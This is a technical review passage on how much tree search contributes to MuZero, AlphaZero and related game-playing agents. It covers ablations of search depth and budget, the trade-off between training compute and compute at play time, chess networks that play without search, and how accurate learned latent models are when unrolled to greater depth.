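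Shallow search suffices for training, perhaps because the value estimates and network weights provide much of the foresight that would otherwise come from the tree. The result therefore doesn't show that the tasks need no foresight. But this has limits. In Sokoban, the Data agent failed to learn with one-step policy targets, even though it had ten-step value targets and good training games.

Muesli is the most thorough test of the idea, because it uses one-step look-ahead for everything that Hamrick and colleagues varied. For each move, the model predicts the reward r̂ and the value v̂ of the next position, which gives the estimate r̂ + γv̂. The training target then changes the prior according to each move's estimated advantage:

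target(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(clip(advantage(a), −1, 1))

The clip limits the advantage to between −1 and 1, which limits how far one badly wrong estimate can change the policy. At most tanh(0.5), or about 46%, of the probability can shift between moves, however many moves there are. Muesli also uses a second term to learn from real returns over several steps, and removing these returns lowered its scores considerably. Muesli plays by sampling from the prior.

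On 57 Atari games with a large network, Muesli reached a median of 1,041% of the human score, against 1,047% for the then-current version of MuZero. The standard error was about 40 points for each, so the difference was negligible. This strongly supports the claim that Atari needs no deep search, though the evidence isn't fully independent because Fabio Viola, Arthur Guez and Théophane Weber worked on both Muesli and the controlled study.

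In an experiment with a smaller network, Hessel and colleagues compared Muesli with agents that used MCTS for training and for play. Muesli and depth-limited MCTS both beat MCTS without a depth limit. They suggest that small models are too inaccurate for deep search. If so, the best depth depends on network size as well as on the task.

The result was different in 9×9 Go, where Muesli learned by self-play without deep search and won about 75% of its games against Pachi, but an agent that used MCTS with 150 simulations was stronger. Adding search to Muesli only at test time closed part of the gap. Muesli's 75% was still slightly higher than the 72% that full MuZero won against Pachi in the earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues. They trained their Go agents for only 100,000 updates on batches of 16, while Muesli trained on five billion frames. This short training may partly explain why their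 Go prior won only 40% of its games.

### Choosing moves inside the tree, and the training budget

MuZero normally applies the pUCT rule at every level of the search tree. Hamrick and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by varying the depth to which pUCT was applied (1, 2, 3, 6 or unlimited) and sampling moves from the prior below that depth. At depth 1, pUCT selects only the first move of each simulation, and the rest is a random line of play that is likely under the prior.

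The study found that using pUCT deeper in the search tree had no effect on the trained prior in seven of the tasks. In Go, agents tended to do better when the search used pUCT deeper in the tree, but the trend was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06). The simplest kind of search needs no tree, so a program can run its lines of play in parallel.

The number of simulations during training mattered much more. A larger budget strengthened the prior in every task, though the trend in Go was only borderline. Go agents didn't learn at all with the smallest budgets, while two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. The largest budgets, however, lowered scores in many tasks.

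The failures at small budgets reflect the training target as much as the search. For these runs, Hamrick and colleagues used a target proportional to prior(a) · exp(Q(a)/0.1), with Q set to zero for moves the search hadn't visited. They knew that setting Q to zero introduced bias, but it worked better than using the value estimate for those moves. They didn't tune the 0.1 for each task. Gumbel MuZero, which chooses and scores moves differently, later learned 9×9 Go with two simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports the same for a sliding-tile game with random new tiles, using a combination of Gumbel and Stochastic MuZero.

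More simulations still help these newer agents, especially when they search further ahead. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a training schedule that uses more simulations in later rounds. In their example with 300 training rounds and an average of 16 simulations, most of the early rounds use two and the last ten use 200.

### More search during play

Next, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained MuZero agents and varied only the number of simulations at test time, up to 625. They left out Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found a large benefit from longer searches. Over the other seven tasks, searching with the usual budget beat playing from the prior by a median of 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget. Longer searches helped in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman, and made no clear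 difference elsewhere.

Model errors that build up along the longer imagined lines could explain the drop. To check, Hamrick and colleagues repeated the test with the real simulator instead of the model, keeping the same prior and value estimates. More simulations then helped in every task except Hero, and the drop disappeared, so the model probably caused it. But the median improvement over the ordinary agent was only about 2 points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations.

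Ms. Pacman was the main exception. The agent's score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but part of this gain came from information it shouldn't have had. The simulator stores when the ghosts will stop being edible, which a player can't tell from the last few screens.

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many standard tasks may not test sophisticated reasoning, including some that seem to require it, like Sokoban. The prior alone solved 85% of Sokoban levels. If so, the small benefit of search during play is due more to the choice of tasks than to search itself.

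It may also reflect how well the prior had already learned from search. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero only on recorded play from 46 Atari games. The scores below are medians on a scale where 100 is the level of the agent that produced the recordings.

| How the agent chose moves | Prior trained to imitate the recorded moves | Prior trained on search results |
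|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the prior | 54.0 | 203.2 |
| Highest value | 159.2 | 239.9 |
| MCTS | 169.7 | 265.3 |

Search tripled the score of the prior trained only by imitation and added 31% to the score of the prior trained on searches. Even the 31% gain is much larger than Hamrick and colleagues found in their two Atari games, where the prior alone reached 92.5% and 100.3% of full MuZero's score. An agent that learns from recordings can't try out its own mistakes and learn from the results, so search may have more errors to correct.

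Planners outside the MuZero family can depend far more on search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tests planners that score many candidate action sequences with a learned model. In Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and in 67.4% with a large one. MuZero's prior has been trained on the results of many searches, so it gives search a much better starting point.

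An average over whole games can also hide the few positions in which search matters. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied this with AlphaZero-style agents in games that don't pause while the agent searches. They trained a small extra network to choose how long to search in each position. The agent could run 32 simulations per frame and search for one to four frames. A longer search produced a better move, but the agent had to play one to three moves from the prior while searching.

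In Tetris, the agent scored 27.6 with the best fixed search time and 45.6 with a search time chosen for each position. It searched briefly when the board was nearly empty and usually for longer when it was crowded. In Pac-Man and Snake, the gains were about 10% and 11%. Muppidi and colleagues cite Hamrick and colleagues for the idea that the value of extra simulations varies sharply between states, but that earlier study compared only whole tasks. Muppidi and colleagues' own results are better evidence for the idea, although they come from exact simulators rather than learned models.

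### The collapse under breadth-first search

The worst failure came when Hamrick and colleagues kept the trained networks but replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every move from the current position before looking deeper. The search ignored the prior, passed the best value up the tree instead of the average, and played the move with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even with the real simulator.

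Sokoban shows the problem in its simplest form. With five simulations, the search evaluates the position after each of the five moves and picks the move with the highest value. With the real simulator, these positions are exact, and at this depth there are no values to average. Yet the agent did much worse than one that played from the prior.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to value estimates being less reliable after moves the trained agent rarely makes, a weakness that Hallak and colleagues later measured in Rainbow agents. Breadth-first search gives the positions after such moves the same chance as any other to look best. In Sokoban, even small errors can change which move is chosen. With a discount of 0.99, taking a wasted step and then stepping back delays the reward by two moves and lowers the value by only about 2%, so an error of that size can make the wasted step look as good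 as the right one.

MCTS partly avoids this because the prior keeps most simulations on familiar moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* adds that the prior may keep the search where the learned model is accurate.

Choosing by value doesn't always fail. On recorded Atari games, the agent that took the move with the highest value beat the one that sampled from the prior, 239.9 to 203.2. This may be because the recordings came from a different agent, DQN. The network would then have learned values for positions that its own prior would have avoided, and fewer moves would have led to unfamiliar positions.

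### Unseen mazes

An agent with a model of the game might use search to cope with situations it never met in training. To test this in Minipacman, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and evaluated them on new ones, some from the same generator and some with a hand-made layout like that of Ms. Pacman.

Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and scores then dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, most of all for agents that had seen few mazes. But those scores levelled off far below the scores of agents trained on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator makes no mistakes, the remaining errors must come from the prior and the value estimates.

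This makes it unclear what a model is useful for. Even a perfect model only partly makes up for a prior and values that don't generalize to a new maze, and if they do generalize, the agent may not need the model to play there.

Later experiments by Anand and colleagues, including Hamrick, gave stronger support for learning a model than for searching with it. On game levels not seen in training, MuZero's score rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when they also trained it to predict its own future latent states. This extra training barely helped with only 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more.

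New goals were harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, where it succeeded 77.2% of the time. On tasks it hadn't seen, it succeeded 17.7% of the time, against 10.8% for the agent without a model. The researchers didn't vary the search depth in any of these tests, and they note that looking a single step ahead may have been enough.

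## Playing strength of trained agents with and without search

Board games give the clearest measurements of what search adds to a trained network, because the same program can compete with and without search on one rating scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered two versions of AlphaGo Zero in a tournament, one that used tree search and one that always played the raw network's most probable move.

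The players' ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a 200-point lead gives about 76%. Every program that searched had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

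Removing search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula is taken literally, the raw network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check that directly, and the rating depends on results against players of intermediate strength.

The raw network was still a strong player. Its expected score was about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With one forward pass per move, the new network therefore played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which was two years older, did with its full search.

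The quality of the network also matters when the search stays the same. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's convolutional design with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. They measured both gains with search, so the figures don't show how much each change improves play without it.

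### Diminishing returns in chess

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of search grows for a much smaller AlphaZero-style program. Its network has 6.32 million parameters and learned chess from random weights in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. During training, it searched with 300 visits per move at first and 800 later. Braun then tested the final network at five search budgets against the chess engine Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

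| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches supplied half of the total gain, and the next thousandfold increase supplied the rest. Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of about 50 points, which is small compared with most of the differences. At the two largest budgets, the program explored 4 or 16 paths at once without waiting for each result, so the table may slightly understate the strength possible at those budgets.

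Braun's numbers support gwern's premise in the LessWrong dispute that returns from search fall off steeply, but not the conclusion that the network supplies nearly all of the playing strength. Search adds a great deal of strength before its returns fall. With 100 searches, the program's expected score against its own policy is 99%.

### MuZero with more and less time

AlphaGo Zero and Braun's program search with the real rules, but MuZero searches with a learned model, which could add more errors as searches get longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by giving a trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move, compared with the tenth of a second that its 800 simulations took in training. MuZero kept getting stronger and matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, even when its searches were 100 times longer than in training.

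These searches must have gone well beyond the five-step unroll used in training. The main line of Frankston and Howard's RMCTS is about 8 or 22 moves long with 800 simulations, depending on the prior, and would grow to about 15 or 43 moves with 80,000. MuZero's selection rule distributes visits differently, but the order of magnitude should be similar. Extra search in Go therefore still helped when g was applied more times in a row than in training.

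Extra search helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Atari agent with 50 simulations per move and then varied the number in play. The average score over 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and fell a little with many more. Play with a single simulation, which they treat as play from the policy network, was already good. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

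Model errors may not be the whole explanation, since Hamrick and colleagues found only small median gains from extra search even with the real simulator. The Atari average also hides differences between games. Each game's score is scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, and a few games reach enormous percentages. In MuZero's final results, Assault, Krull and Time Pilot together account for 28% of the sum over all 57 games. Even a large improvement from search in a game where MuZero scores only a few hundred per cent would barely change the average.

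Search also can't make up for rewards the network has never learned to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long sequence of correct moves to earn the first points, MuZero scored 0 with search, compared with a human score of 4,753.

### Little search in training, and the gap that remains

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained separate networks on Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all with 50. As with Gumbel MuZero in Go, the results therefore show how search affects learning rather than play. Six simulations per move were enough to learn an effective policy, even though the search couldn't try all eight of the game's moves. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster and scored much higher.

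Another experiment on Ms. Pacman removed search altogether. It kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning, which trains the network to predict the value of each move from the rewards that follow. This agent matched the final score of R2D2, the best earlier agent without a model, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. The comparison can't separate the effect of search in training from its effect in play, because the Q-learning agent searched in neither. It also lacked MuZero's policy targets.

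A further test measured how well one network played at different points in training with different search budgets, including no search. In Ms. Pacman, the network played better at every point with search than when it took the raw policy's most probable move. The same was true in Go, where the gap was much larger.

The gap between playing with and without search is compatible with the policy learning from search, because each improvement in the network also strengthens the next search. The network learns what earlier searches found, while its current search finds something more. The gap would close only if search stopped changing the network's choices, for example because the network already played perfectly. A network of limited size may also be unable to store everything its searches discover.

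### Exchanging training for search

If training and search can both improve play, an agent might use more of one to save on the other. Andy Jones measured the exchange rate in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using AlphaZero agents that played Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, the computation needed to reach a given Elo rating approximately followed

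log₁₀(test compute) = −1.2 · log₁₀(training compute) + 0.004 · Elo + 29

The constant 29 depends on the units and on the zero point of the rating scale. The coefficient −1.2 means that with ten times as much training, an agent can reach the same rating with about 15 times less computation in play, since 10^1.2 is 15.8. This stops once the search has shrunk to a single node, because it can't shrink further.

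The formula allows a rough check on gwern's bet that a larger MuZero, given ten to a thousand times more computing power, could match the searching version from its policy alone. To cut the computation in play by a factor of 800, an agent would need 10^(log₁₀(800)/1.2), or about 260, times as much training, which falls within gwern's range. The figure is rough because the formula measures arithmetic operations rather than simulations, and a larger network uses more operations in every forward pass, which offsets part of the reduction.

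The formula is also risky to apply far from small Hex boards, because it was fitted to experiments rather than derived from the algorithm. It implies that each tenfold increase in search adds the same 250 Elo points, but in Braun's chess program the gain fell from 469 to 137. Jones's agents searched with the exact rules, whereas MuZero searches with a learned model. In Atari, MuZero stops improving at about 100 simulations, so searching beyond that point can't replace training.

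### Separating the policy, the values and the depth of search

A rating difference doesn't show which part of the agent produced it. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2022) analysed AlphaZero's components in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*. They used a version of noughts and crosses, with four in a row needed to win on a 4×9 board, that requires planning but is small enough for detailed analysis. As the agents learned, their value estimates became more accurate and their searches went deeper. Earlier modelling work had found the same two changes in people learning to plan.

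Both changes increased playing strength, but the quality of the policy contributed most. The three quantities are hard to separate, because a policy that favours fewer moves also makes the search tree deeper at the same budget. When an agent appears to plan further ahead as it learns, much of that depth may therefore come from the policy prior.

### Chess networks without a tree search

A sufficiently good network might not need tree search at all. Ruoss and colleagues pursued this idea in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), training a transformer to predict how Stockfish would evaluate each chess move. Their player runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

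This player compares the predicted consequences of every legal move, so a position with 30 legal moves takes 30 forward passes. This one-ply value lookup (a ply is one move by one player) builds no tree, but it resembles a search with D = 1 that ignores the policy prior. Hamrick and colleagues saw play collapse when their agents chose moves in a similar way. The results probably differ because this player's training data included Stockfish's evaluations of bad moves, whereas a network trained on its own games sees few of them.

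The player's rating depends on its opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that it was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess but only 2,299 in a tournament of chess engines. They avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them in games with classical time limits.

Chessformer, a transformer design by Monroe and colleagues (2026), chooses moves from its policy in a single forward pass. The version that Miłosz and colleagues used comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. It has 191 million parameters in 15 layers and represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square. It learned its policy by imitating the visit counts of tree searches, as MuZero's prior does. Its rating against engines is about 2,374.

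### Why a good prior may be a poor player

Miłosz and colleagues argue that a prior trained to guide a search is the wrong policy to play without one. Visit counts record how a search divided its visits among moves, which is only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that can't search. A search benefits from a prior that favors several good moves, because the search can correct their order. Without search, the agent plays the prior's top-ranked move, so ranking the best move second is as bad as leaving it out.

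The best move may also depend on how the program will choose its later moves. A sacrifice that wins only if ten exact moves follow can be the right choice if the program will search at each of them, but a mistake if it won't.

Another problem is that a network playing without search reaches positions unlike those it learned from. Its training games were between players that searched, and it makes different mistakes from theirs. Miłosz and colleagues also cite evidence that later layers of a related Leela network can override a winning move found in earlier ones.

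Their remedy is to let the network play against itself without search and learn from the results. For a move a that leads from position s to s′, they estimate the advantage as

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so 1 − v(s′) is the value for the player who just moved. Training makes the move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The network thus learns from values one ply ahead, though it doesn't look them up when it plays a real game.

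Training of this kind tends to concentrate on one move too early. Once a move's probability is close to zero, the network no longer plays it and can't discover that it was good. The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead minimise

−A · log π(a|s) + β · Σ p(b) log(p(b)/π(b)), with the sum over all legal moves b

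where p is the policy of the original Chessformer, π is the new policy and β is usually 0.01. (A separate term trains the value estimate.) The sum is KL(p, π), the same form of penalty that Grill and colleagues found behind MuZero's visit counts. It becomes very large if the new policy abandons a move that the original considered promising, but it puts hardly any pressure on the policy to keep bad moves.

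During training, a sampling temperature controls how randomly the network plays. It equals the entropy of the network's forecast of a win, draw or loss, so it ranges from 0 when the result is certain to about 1.1 when all three are equally likely. In one endgame, the original policy gave 68.7% to a checkmate and 26.6% to a check that didn't end the game. The forecast was so close to certain that the temperature fell to 0.008, and the network then always chose the mate. In a balanced opening, the temperature was 0.89 and the probabilities barely changed.

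### Better at puzzles, barely stronger in games

The fine-tuning took 2,000 updates on 1,024 positions each, or about two million moves. In the tests, every version played its most probable move. The four self-play versions in the table were all trained with the adjustable temperature.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2,400 or more | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.85% | 60.01% | 0 |
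| Self-play, no penalty | 94.06% | 60.50% | +9.8 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | 62.30% | −5.8 |
| Self-play, KL(π, p) | 94.83% | 62.67% | +16.2 |
| Self-play, KL(p, π) | 94.87% | 62.67% | +11.7 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.80% | 67.95% | −258.0 |

The new penalty helped most with long combinations, raising the share of mates in four that the network solved from 77% to 81%. The gain in games was much smaller. The best result for KL(p, π), +16.6 points, came from a version trained at a fixed temperature, which won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321 against the original network. Margins of error are about 8 points, each setting had only one training run, and Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many runs exaggerates the gain. Swapping the two policies in the penalty worked equally well for playing strength.

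The 17-point gain is weak support for the claim that visit counts are the wrong thing to imitate. If the mismatch had weakened Chessformer's play a lot, one might expect removing it to add more. Two million moves may be too few to remove the mismatch, or visit counts may already be close to the best target for a network of this size.

The network trained directly on puzzle solutions is stronger evidence for the argument about positions. It became by far the best at puzzles, but its playing strength fell sharply. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on positions from outside its own games. An extreme entropy bonus had a similar effect: the resulting network still solved 83% of a smaller puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Puzzle scores alone are therefore poor evidence that a network can play well without search.

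Miłosz and colleagues also looked at which mistakes the training corrected. Across 231,739 puzzle positions, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840. In 71% of these cases the right move was its second choice, and the version with the KL(p, π) penalty corrected 29% of those. That version corrected about 41% of the mistakes in which the original network had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 in which that probability was below 0.05. A tree search can still reach such low-probability moves, since with a large enough budget pUCT visits every move with a prior above zero.

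A policy that plays well on its own may also be a poor guide for search. Without a penalty, self-play put 99.9% of the probability on a single sequence of four opening moves. This hardly affected the network's strength when it played alone, but a tree search guided by this prior would have almost no alternative moves to compare.

The way the network chooses moves from its policy can affect playing strength far more than this fine-tuning does. When the original Chessformer sampled its moves, the adjustable temperature alone made it 361 Elo points stronger than sampling from the unmodified probabilities. This supports the suspicion that sampling weakened the agents that Hamrick and colleagues tested without search.

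### Learning how long to search

All the players so far used a fixed amount of search or none. In the real-time games of Muppidi and colleagues, a small extra network, the gate, chooses a search time of k frames for each position. While the search runs, the agent plays its prior's most probable move in each of the first k − 1 frames, which takes about two milliseconds per move to compute. In the last frame, it plays the move the search found.

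By then the position has changed, so the search plans for the later position by including the same k − 1 prior moves in its tree. The average is 32 simulations per frame regardless of the gate's output, so the agent can concentrate computation on certain moves only by playing others without search.

Muppidi and colleagues first trained an AlphaZero-style planner for each game and froze its weights. They then trained the gate by reinforcement learning on the ordinary game score. The value of a search time k is

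rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

so the formula needs no separate charge for thinking. If the agent searches for too long, it loses points because the game has moved on.

In Tetris, where the gate helped most, the best fixed search time was three frames, but the gate never chose three. In Snake, it mostly chose one frame, but the share of times it chose three frames rose from 3.2% to 13.5% just after the snake had eaten and grown longer.

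In Muppidi and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the agent's search took one frame when a ghost was close and up to four when the nearest ghost was far away, presumably because a nearby ghost could catch the agent during a long search. This is almost the reverse of how they describe the gate, which they say plans deeply when the situation is dangerous or constrained.

They also tested two board games with clocks, Hex on an 11×11 board and Go on a 9×9 board. The position doesn't change while a player searches, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's time. A player whose time runs out must choose its remaining moves from the prior alone. Averaged over five clock settings, the gate scored 0.58 per game in Hex, against 0.43 for the best fixed budget and 0.46 for the best hand-written rule. In Go it scored 0.59, against 0.51 and 0.50 respectively. The gate usually chose the smallest search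 when it had little time on the clock, and used larger searches much more often when it had plenty.

Muppidi and colleagues tested which inputs the gate relies on by replacing them with zeros, one at a time. Removing the internal features of the planner's network cut the Tetris score from 44.0 to 33.2 and the Pac-Man score from 2,246 to 1,813. Removing the planner's value estimate made little difference. The features may therefore carry information about when a search is worthwhile that the value estimate lacks. However, neither change lowered the score in Snake, and the gate was not trained with zeroed inputs, so the zeros themselves could have disrupted its choices.

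The gate also worked without retraining when the game ran on one GPU and the search on another, so the game kept running during the search. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. On the slowest GPU at twelve frames per second, the Tetris search missed about half of its deadlines.

All of this depends on an exact simulator, which the search uses to compute the state the game will be in when its move arrives. Muppidi and colleagues leave a MuZero version to future work. Such an agent would have to predict the intervening frames with g, so choosing a longer search would make its starting position less certain.

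## How accurate the learned model is at greater depth

The deeper MuZero searches, the more often it applies the dynamics function g to g's own output, and an error in one imagined state carries over into the next. The useful search depth therefore depends on how fast these errors grow. The errors are hard to measure because MuZero doesn't learn to predict the next board or screen, and an imagined state can differ from the real one in ways that don't affect play.

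### What the model has to get right

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a standard that ignores such differences. It uses a version of the Bellman operator, T_π, that averages over the moves a policy π would play instead of taking the best one. T_π turns any function v that gives each state a number into a new function, T_π v. The learned model has its own version, T̃_π. For a given set of policies and set of functions, the model is value equivalent to the real environment if T̃_π v = T_π v for every π and v in those sets.

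Each added policy or function is another test that a model must pass, so fewer models do. In a problem with ten states, two moves and known rewards, the set of possible transition tables has 180 dimensions. Testing with two independent policies and five independent functions reduces this to at most 100, and with ten independent functions only the true table remains.

MuZero-style models are meant to leave out details that don't matter for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. For example, models that differ only in whether they move a game's background clouds correctly, freeze them or turn them into noise are equally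 good for planning. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error by this standard. A loss of zero would therefore guarantee proper value equivalence, but real training never reaches zero.

An imagined state may also match no possible position. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a move leads to a position worth 0 or a position worth 1. MuZero's g is deterministic and can't output both, but it can output a latent state with a value of 0.5. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can match the expected value one step ahead in every state.

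They also found that MuZero's loss penalises a model for making random predictions, even with the right probabilities, because it adds the variance of the predicted values to the error. In the coin toss, a model that predicts 0 or 1 with the right odds has an average squared error of 0.5, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The in-between state therefore gets a lower loss than random predictions of the two real outcomes. Someone who decoded that state into a board might see a mixture of two positions and take it for a mistake, even though its value is exactly right.

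### Errors in predicted rewards

*What model does MuZero learn?* tests how close trained agents come to value equivalence. Jinke He and three colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. During training, they unrolled the model for ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout.

For a sequence of h moves from a real state, they measured

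error = |Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ|, with both sums over k = 0 to h − 1

where r is the real reward and r̂ is the reward g predicts. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the signed difference over the sequences it would play and then took the absolute value. The measure leaves out the value estimate that MuZero's search adds at the end of a line, so it tests the predicted rewards alone. It would reveal little about Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game.

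The model's predictions were almost exact over a few steps when the moves came from the agent's own behaviour, but the error grew with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps that training covered. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

The researchers tested the model on every sequence of eight moves in Cart Pole and four moves in the other two games, which is 256 sequences per state in each game. The less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. This pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agent's play became more predictable.

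Many of those sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so errors there might not matter. Another test used models saved during training to evaluate the same agent's policies from different points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent had when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the policies the agent would learn later. If a model doesn't predict a higher return for a better policy, searching deeper in that model won't find the policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games, but the general pattern was the same.

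### Searching with the model alone

He et al. then tested how much the model contributes to search. They replaced the value estimates in MCTS with random moves, played inside the model from the leaf of each simulation. The search could look up to 16 moves ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran the search with either the learned model or the real simulator, and with either the trained prior or a uniform prior, which gives every move the same probability.

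Search with the learned model and a uniform prior had some success in Cart Pole, though far less than with the real simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior and enough simulations, search beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the real simulator. It never beat the prior in Breakout.

Testing the model on random continuations is harsher than ordinary play, because they lead into the kind of sequences where the model is least accurate. Ordinary MuZero search, which uses value estimates, played substantially better than the prior in all three games throughout training. Much of that advantage may come from the value estimates rather than from the model's ability to predict a long line of play.

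Part of the gap between the agents with and without search also comes from how they chose their moves. In the main comparison, the agent without search sampled from the prior instead of taking its most probable move. The searching agent sampled too, but the temperature could make its choice much less random. At a temperature of 0.35, the setting for Lunar Lander, an agent choosing between two moves plays the one with 80% of the visits about 98% of the time.

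### A second role for the prior

If the policy prior only saved search time, as it does in AlphaZero, a search with a uniform prior should catch up when given more simulations. The performance gap between the two priors shrank with the real simulator, but with the learned model it was larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and didn't close quickly.

*What model does MuZero learn?* explains this as follows. The prior learns to match the agent's behaviour, and the model is most accurate for that behaviour, so the prior keeps the search where the model's predictions are good. A test on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps supports this explanation. When the search used the trained prior instead of a uniform one, its visit counts stayed closer to the trained prior, and the model's predictions along the simulated lines had smaller errors.

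Grill and colleagues found that MuZero's visit counts reflect a penalty for moving away from the prior. This penalty also limits the damage from model errors, but only indirectly, because the prior contains no estimate of how wrong the model is. The penalty discourages a rarely tried good move just as much as a bad one.

### Two latent states for the same position

Reward errors don't measure how the imagined states change with depth. *Visualizing MuZero Models* compares these states directly in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Joery de Vries and colleagues gave MuZero latent states of only four numbers, then projected them into three dimensions and plotted them.

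The plots largely preserved the map of the car's positions and speeds but distorted it. States that the car can reach quickly from one another lay close together, while states that look similar lay far apart if the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other.

The researchers then traced one sequence of moves through the latent space in two ways. First they encoded every real observation with h, and then they encoded only the first observation and applied g for every later step. The two paths ran through different regions of the latent space, although they represented the same sequence, and the same thing happened in repeated runs.

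MuZero's loss does not pull the two paths together. The prediction function f can learn to give the right value in both regions, so the drift doesn't necessarily make search less accurate. If g caches partial results in the latent state, as Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest, some difference might be useful. The drawback is that f may have to learn the same thing separately for each region.

De Vries and colleagues tried adding a penalty on the distance between the paths:

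Σ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sᵏ‖²

The penalty could change g but not the encodings g had to match. In MountainCar, where rewards are rare, the agents learned faster with the penalty but reached the same final score. The penalty didn't help in CartPole, where every step brings a reward.

They also "blindfolded" trained agents, giving them a real observation only every so many steps and having them act on imagined states in between. All of the agents still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although the model had been unrolled for only three steps in training. One agent trained with the consistency penalty coped with 200 steps, the full length of an episode, so it needed only the starting observation. These results come from single runs on a very simple task, but they show that a model can remain useful far beyond its training unroll length.

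### Decoding the nodes of a search tree

Guei and colleagues used their decoder to inspect imagined states in larger games (9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). They ran g along the moves of real games and decoded the imagined states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the stones were clear after a few steps but blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, mistakes appeared sooner, especially in small or moving objects such as the ball, paddle and ghosts.

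When the learned dynamics function g was run from the opening position to the end of a board game, the decoded boards still roughly followed the real game. In Atari, the decoded screens followed the real ones only if each prediction started from a real observation five steps earlier, the same number of steps the model was unrolled in training.

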